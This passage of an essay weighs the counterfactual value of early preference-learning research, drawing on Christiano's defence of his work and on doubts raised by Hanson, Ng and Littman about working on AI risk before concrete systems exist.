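Christiano defended his work by arguing that ChatGPT would have been nearly as successful if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations, and that someone would have developed preference learning anyway. Both points lower the estimate of the harm his work may have done, but they lower the estimate of its benefit by about as much. If the method was coming anyway, early research can be credited only with making it arrive sooner.

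The useful work also came from people close to the technology. According to Filan (2021), Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing a PhD in learning theory, and his co-authors included leading researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Amodei and colleagues avoided talk of superintelligence because they agreed with critics that it could lead to imprecise speculation. This counts in favour of Ng and Hanson, who doubted that anyone could do much about machines that existed only in the abstract.

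Christiano shares part of Hanson's view. He expects most of the effective safety work to come from people studying systems much closer to being dangerous. He also conceded that the more ambitious methods he wanted to build on preference learning needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, and that researchers could therefore have waited and worked on something else.

Preference learning is a counterexample to Hanson's advice to wait for a definite problem and to Littman's airbag argument. Researchers developed the technique on Atari games and simulated robots, and nobody in 2017 knew that language models would become the main route to advanced AI. The technique still worked on language models, because comparing two answers is much like comparing two video clips.

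Nobody can know what would have happened if these people had done something else. The earlier experiments suggest that somebody would have found preference learning eventually, and companies had a strong commercial reason to look for it once they had language models to sell. But Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered training on human judgements too expensive to be practical. If he is right, the early work may have brought the method forward by a few years, and without it ChatGPT's users would have had a cruder system. It is much harder to say whether that made a catastrophe less likely, because the answer depends on how well the method works on systems that don't exist yet.
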